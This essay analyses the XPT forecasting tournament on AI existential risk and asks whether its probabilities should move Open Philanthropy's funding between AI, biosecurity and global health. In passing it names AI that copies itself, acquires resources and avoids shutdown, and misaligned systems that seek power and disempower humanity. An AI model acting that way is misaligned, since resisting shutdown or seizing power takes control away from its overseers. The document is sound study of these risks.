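Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

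Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding and lack of effort are poor explanations for the remaining gap. But the researchers had deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed with each other, so the result shows how hard it is to change the minds of committed opponents. Undecided experts might respond differently.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 and would mostly be known by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a concerned participant whose estimate starts at 25%. This participant thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the answer is yes and rise to 29.7% if it is no.

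0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average has to equal the starting estimate, because anyone who expects to become less worried should be less worried already. A question is more informative when the two possible estimates are further apart. The example question is 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and at least half of the participants in each group had a question that was about as informative or more so.

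The best question for narrowing the gap between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Skeptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet the researchers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

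Most of the disagreement was about later events. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than people in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. They nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI and the skeptics giving 30%.

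Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about which group should have changed its mind. One suggested that people concerned about AI risk have to rely on theory because they are predicting something unprecedented. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good predictive records is a strong sign that this one is wrong too. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but it assumes that people who have predicted other subjects well will also predict AI well.

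### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that have known outcomes. Four of them were about how well AI would do on tests. Three used benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. The fourth was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

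| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results are closely related, since language models improving faster than expected would explain all of them, so the evidence for the experts' view of AI progress is probably closer to what one question would provide. Multiplying the four ratios would favor that view by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

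On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tons and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

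Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or assuming that current trends would continue. Such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

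The organizers had also hoped to learn whose estimates of long-term risk to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of any long-term risk. This is limited evidence, because the accuracy score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still get an average score. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that superforecasters and experts often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. When the two groups make the same short-term forecast, its outcome can't show which group is right about the risk by 2100.

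### From AI progress to AI risk

If people underestimated AI progress, that is some reason to think they also underestimated the risk of extinction, since AI can cause extinction only if it is built. But the risk also depends on what happens after it is built, and wrong forecasts of test scores provide little direct evidence about that.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. They defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or AI that changed the world as much. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%.

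These answers give a rough idea of how much the timing of AI matters. The experts' estimate started about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed the same arrival date. The superforecasters' new estimate was still below the experts' original one. When the question instead assumed that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the superforecasters' estimate was 1% and the experts' was 3%. Only 23 experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But under either version of the question, superforecasters who fully corrected their timelines would raise their estimates several times over without reaching the experts'.

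The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Its two groups almost agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive this century, but their final estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. They also found that progress in many AI capabilities was a poor crux, so better test scores alone would not have changed many participants' minds.

Unexpectedly fast progress gives skeptics a less direct reason to worry more. Their estimates for this century were low partly because they assumed the world usually changes slowly and expected AI to take centuries to displace people. Fast progress is evidence against that assumption, and it would also leave society less time to respond. However, rapid progress without a catastrophe is some evidence that a given level of capability is safer than the concerned group feared. The skeptics should probably raise their estimates, but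 these results don't show by how much.

One way to be more precise is to ask experts how AI capabilities would affect the risk of harm. In a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median biosecurity or biology expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. If a model reaches them, an official can use the second number without guessing how a test score translates into danger. That number is still a judgment, though, and a model reaching those capabilities would not show whether it is accurate.

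The institute has also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month and publishes reports on each round. Surveying the same experts repeatedly could show whether those who underestimated AI progress change their minds about its effects, which a single tournament in 2022 could not. Finding out who was right about those effects will still take years.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favor the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one. Because both groups thought he probably wouldn't, a no would favor the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91.

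## Whether tournament probabilities should move money between causes

AI experts in the XPT gave extinction from AI a probability about eight times as high as superforecasters did. A funder that ranked every grant by expected harm avoided would have to decide which group to believe before setting a budget. Open Philanthropy did not divide its money this way, partly because Holden Karnofsky distrusted calculations built on numbers this uncertain.

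### How the funder divides its budget

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could do the equivalent for a hen for about one cent. By these estimates, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two benefits count equally and none if hens don't matter morally, a disagreement that better data won't settle.

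Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. It makes most sense if returns diminish quickly. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Spending everything on the best one achieves 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while an even split achieves 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, spending everything on the best worldview does more good than an even split only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

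Karnofsky also argued from fairness. If people with different values had to decide before knowing which of them would be rich, they would probably agree that the rich one should fund some of everyone's priorities. More practically, a funder with staff in several causes can change direction quickly if its views change.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's longer account of how to set the shares. He proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. A long-termist bucket would aim to improve civilization's long-run prospects, and near-termist buckets would help people or animals sooner. Each bucket's share would depend on how plausible its worldview seemed, how much was at stake if it was right, and practical considerations. Karnofsky expected to recommend at least half of the money for long-termist work and about 10% for "straightforward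 charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations. The shares would not come from a formula, and the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

A funder can use probabilities directly to compare grants within a bucket, such as AI and biosecurity grants in the long-termist bucket, because the same standard applies to all of them. Probabilities affect the split between buckets less directly. Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as people making a deal in which long-termists get extra money if the risk of permanent civilizational collapse within 100 years goes above X%, and near-termists get extra if it goes below Y%. He gave no values for X and Y. In the XPT, experts put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Extinction is narrower than collapse, but if the thresholds were 4% and 2%, the choice between the experts' and superforecasters'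 forecasts could decide which bucket gained. Karnofsky also wanted to phase in large budget changes over several years, so one surprising tournament probably wouldn't move much money quickly.

Coefficient Giving still uses this approach. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, not by a shared measure of good, and acknowledges that its philosophical reasoning for this is controversial. Berger's description of equalizing returns across funds seems to require a shared measure, so the two accounts are most consistent if he mainly meant funds that share a worldview.

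### A worked comparison

A simple way to value a grant that reduces a risk is:

Value of a grant = probability of the catastrophe × share of that risk removed × harm avoided

Suppose an AI grant and a biosecurity grant cost the same, remove the same share of their respective risks, and prevent equally bad outcomes. The ratio of their values is then just the ratio of the probabilities. These are the XPT medians for 2100:

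| Outcome and group | AI | Engineered pathogens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 to 1 |
| Extinction, experts | 3% | 1% | 3 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.8% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Catastrophe, experts | 12% | 3% | 4 to 1 |

Superforecasters and experts both rate AI as a greater risk than pathogens on both outcomes. Superforecasters are less worried than experts about AI, but they are also less worried about pathogens, so their lower AI estimates are no reason to move money from AI to biosecurity. On extinction, trusting superforecasters instead of experts makes the case for AI over biosecurity about 13 times stronger.

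How much that matters depends on how fast returns diminish. If Karnofsky's guess holds at every scale, doubling a cause's money increases the good it does by about 23%. With the experts' ratio, splitting the money evenly achieves 4 units of good (3 from AI and 1 from the other cause), compared with 3.7 if it all goes to AI. With the superforecasters' ratio, the even split achieves 39 units, compared with about 47 if it all goes to AI. So the superforecasters' ratio, taken literally, supports concentrating on AI, while the experts' ratio supports funding both.

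Taking the 38 to 1 ratio literally would be unwise. The pathogen estimates are less reliable than the AI ones, and if the superforecasters' median for pathogens had been 0.05%, the ratio would be less than 8 to 1. The two risks also overlap, since an AI might use an engineered disease. If a tenth of the AI risk involved pathogens, and biosecurity grants reduced that part as well as they reduce other pathogen risk, the grants would address a total risk of 0.048%, which would also lower the ratio to about 8 to 1.

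The experts' figure for pathogens is also questionable. Williams points out that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for several ways a disaster could start. The median expert expected 0.5 laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 0.68. For biological attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' medians were zero, while the superforecasters' came to about 0.19. Yet the experts thought extinction from pathogens was 100 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to specific events, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

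For a comparison with global health, the size of each risk matters as well as the ratio. Suppose a $10 million grant removes one ten-thousandth of a risk, and extinction would cost eight billion people 40 years of life each. The share removed is invented, and the calculation ignores future generations. The cost of saving a year of life would be:

| Risk reduced | Using superforecasters' probability | Using experts' probability |
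|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | $82 | $10 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | $3,125 | $31 |

GiveWell's 2016 figure for malaria nets was about $100. Both grants come in well below that with the experts' probabilities. With the superforecasters' probabilities, the AI grant is only slightly better than malaria nets and the biosecurity grant is far worse. But if each grant removed a tenth as much risk as assumed, every figure in the table would be ten times higher, and the AI grant would be no better than malaria nets even with the experts' probabilities. A tenfold error in how much risk a grant removes therefore matters more than the eightfold disagreement about AI.

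Counting future people can change the comparison even more. Karnofsky suggested that a near-termist might count benefits to future generations up to a limit of 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. At the upper limit, the biosecurity grant would cost about $31 per year of life even with the superforecasters' probability. He also thought there was a substantial chance, easily over 10%, that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than counting present lives implies. Someone who accepts that multiplier will prefer reducing these risks over buying malaria nets, whichever group is right.

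The XPT did not estimate what a grant achieves, what other funders would do anyway, how quickly returns diminish or how much future people count. Williams suggests asking forecasters for the risk under different policies, which would help estimate what a grant achieves. The difference between the forecasts with and without a policy is an estimate of the policy's effect. A funder would still need to know how much its money changes the chance that anyone adopts the policy.

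### What staff have written

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published a document that uses tournament results to explain its split between AI and biosecurity. As of about the end of 2024, AI made up a minority of the funder's giving, and global health and development had received far more. These proportions don't show what staff thought of the forecasts.

Open Philanthropy planned tournaments on crucial questions for its other focus areas, and Tereick confirmed that it had made past grants partly to inform its own decisions. He also said the XPT had influenced how people in the effective altruism community allocate resources, but he did not name a budget that had changed.

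In October 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagreed, so what individual staff members write about AI risk is not the funder's policy.

Jason Schukraft called the XPT's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview" when he announced a $75,000 prize for it in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). The prize was separate from the contest, which he ran to find essays that could change the funder's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest drew 135 entries, and the six winners shared $225,000. One winning essay argued that investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another that AI systems are unlikely to become deceptive by default.

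Some readers took the awards as a sign that the funder was becoming less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not changed the judges' views much, and that a contest for the best challenges would naturally reward skeptics. He did not say how much the XPT had changed anyone's estimate.

Joe Carlsmith, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In 2023, Open Philanthropy paid for superforecasters to review the report and estimate the probability of each step in its argument, assuming the earlier steps were true.

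| Step | Carlsmith's original estimate | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful, agent-like AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
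| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the probabilities for the first three steps gives 42% for superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three steps, the products are 0.5% and 25%. As in the adversarial collaboration, the main disagreement was about what happens after people build powerful AI.

The superforecasters gave an overall probability of 1%, but their estimates for the six separate steps multiply to only 0.2%. Group estimates don't have to match in this way, but a funder who used 0.2% instead of 1% would value AI work at a fifth as much. The way the question is asked can therefore affect that value about as much as the choice of forecasters.

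Carlsmith moved only somewhat toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on long-term questions without arguments he found convincing. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. A funder who already knows that most outsiders are skeptical likewise learns less from a tournament that confirms it.

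The clearest attempt to connect tournament results to a funding decision concerns science rather than AI. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is worth the danger that it will help people engineer deadly viruses. Using the XPT, he estimated the yearly chance of extinction once such viruses become possible at 0.02286% based on the experts' forecasts and 0.00016% based on the superforecasters'.

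With the experts' estimate, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100–500 years of the world's current wellbeing. The superforecasters' estimate raises that threshold to 20,000–100,000 years. Clancy gave the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. If they were wrong, he saw a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries had already happened and a 50% chance that faster science could reduce the risk. This left about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that the danger makes faster science a mistake.

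Clancy distrusted models that extrapolate so far beyond experience, so he did not base a decision on multiplying that 6% by the value of humanity's future. He recommended funding faster science and risk reduction as separate goals, an approach similar in spirit to worldview diversification. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he said that a calculation of the returns to science underlay Open Philanthropy's Innovation Policy program. This connects his kind of analysis to a real program, but it doesn't show that the XPT set the program's budget. His report also carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Open Philanthropy's.

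A tournament can also change what a program funds without changing how much it spends. Rosenberg's example is the call for proposals on better AI benchmarks. XPT participants expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those tests did little to explain why participants disagreed about AI's impact. Both findings are good reasons to pay for harder and more informative tests. Rosenberg says his institute heard that the tournament had influenced the call's design. He also says the institute has done commissioned research to inform Coefficient Giving's grants, but does not name the grants.

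### How far to defer to superforecasters

The best reason to give superforecasters some weight is that they are relatively independent of the people who persuaded the funder to worry about AI. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that Open Philanthropy had encountered the case for long-termism largely through the effective altruism community, and that the views of that community's most knowledgeable members had helped change his mind. Many XPT experts came from the same community, so their agreement with the funder is weaker evidence than agreement from outsiders would be. Superforecasters also have public records of accuracy, although mostly on short-term questions.

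Clancy added some evidence of bias among the experts. The third of XPT participants most concerned about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or supervolcano, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%. The least concerned third put it at 0.01%. Opinions about AI should have little bearing on estimates of asteroid risk, so general pessimism or optimism probably affects estimates of both AI and natural risks. Clancy thinks pessimism among experts is more likely, because pessimists may choose to study catastrophes, and he saw no reason why people who underestimate catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments.

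A plausible reason, though, is that few of the possible disasters happen during most short tournaments, so people who habitually expect little change score well. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and a group's independence is less useful when it knows less about the subject.

There is little direct evidence about how accurately experts forecast biological attacks. Clancy cites a project in which experts estimated the chances of attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoint estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. If attacks occur independently and 2.75 was the right average, there would be one or none about 24% of the time. He also cites a study of development programs in which superforecasters and academics made about equally accurate best guesses, but superforecasters gave better ranges. Neither result helps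 much in judging the accuracy of extinction forecasts.

Giving some weight to both groups seems more reasonable than choosing one. If a funder applied Clancy's 3 to 1 odds in favor of the superforecasters to both risks, its average estimates would be about 1% for AI and 0.26% for engineered pathogens. The ratio would be 4 to 1, close to the experts' 3 to 1, because the experts' higher estimates contribute most to each average. It would approach the superforecasters' 38 to 1 only if the funder were almost completely confident in them.

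In the $10 million example, this would raise the cost of saving a year of life from $10 to $30 for AI and from $31 to $121 for biosecurity. AI would still look better than malaria nets, while biosecurity would look slightly worse. So biosecurity has the most to lose from trusting superforecasters, though that result depends on the answers of seven experts.
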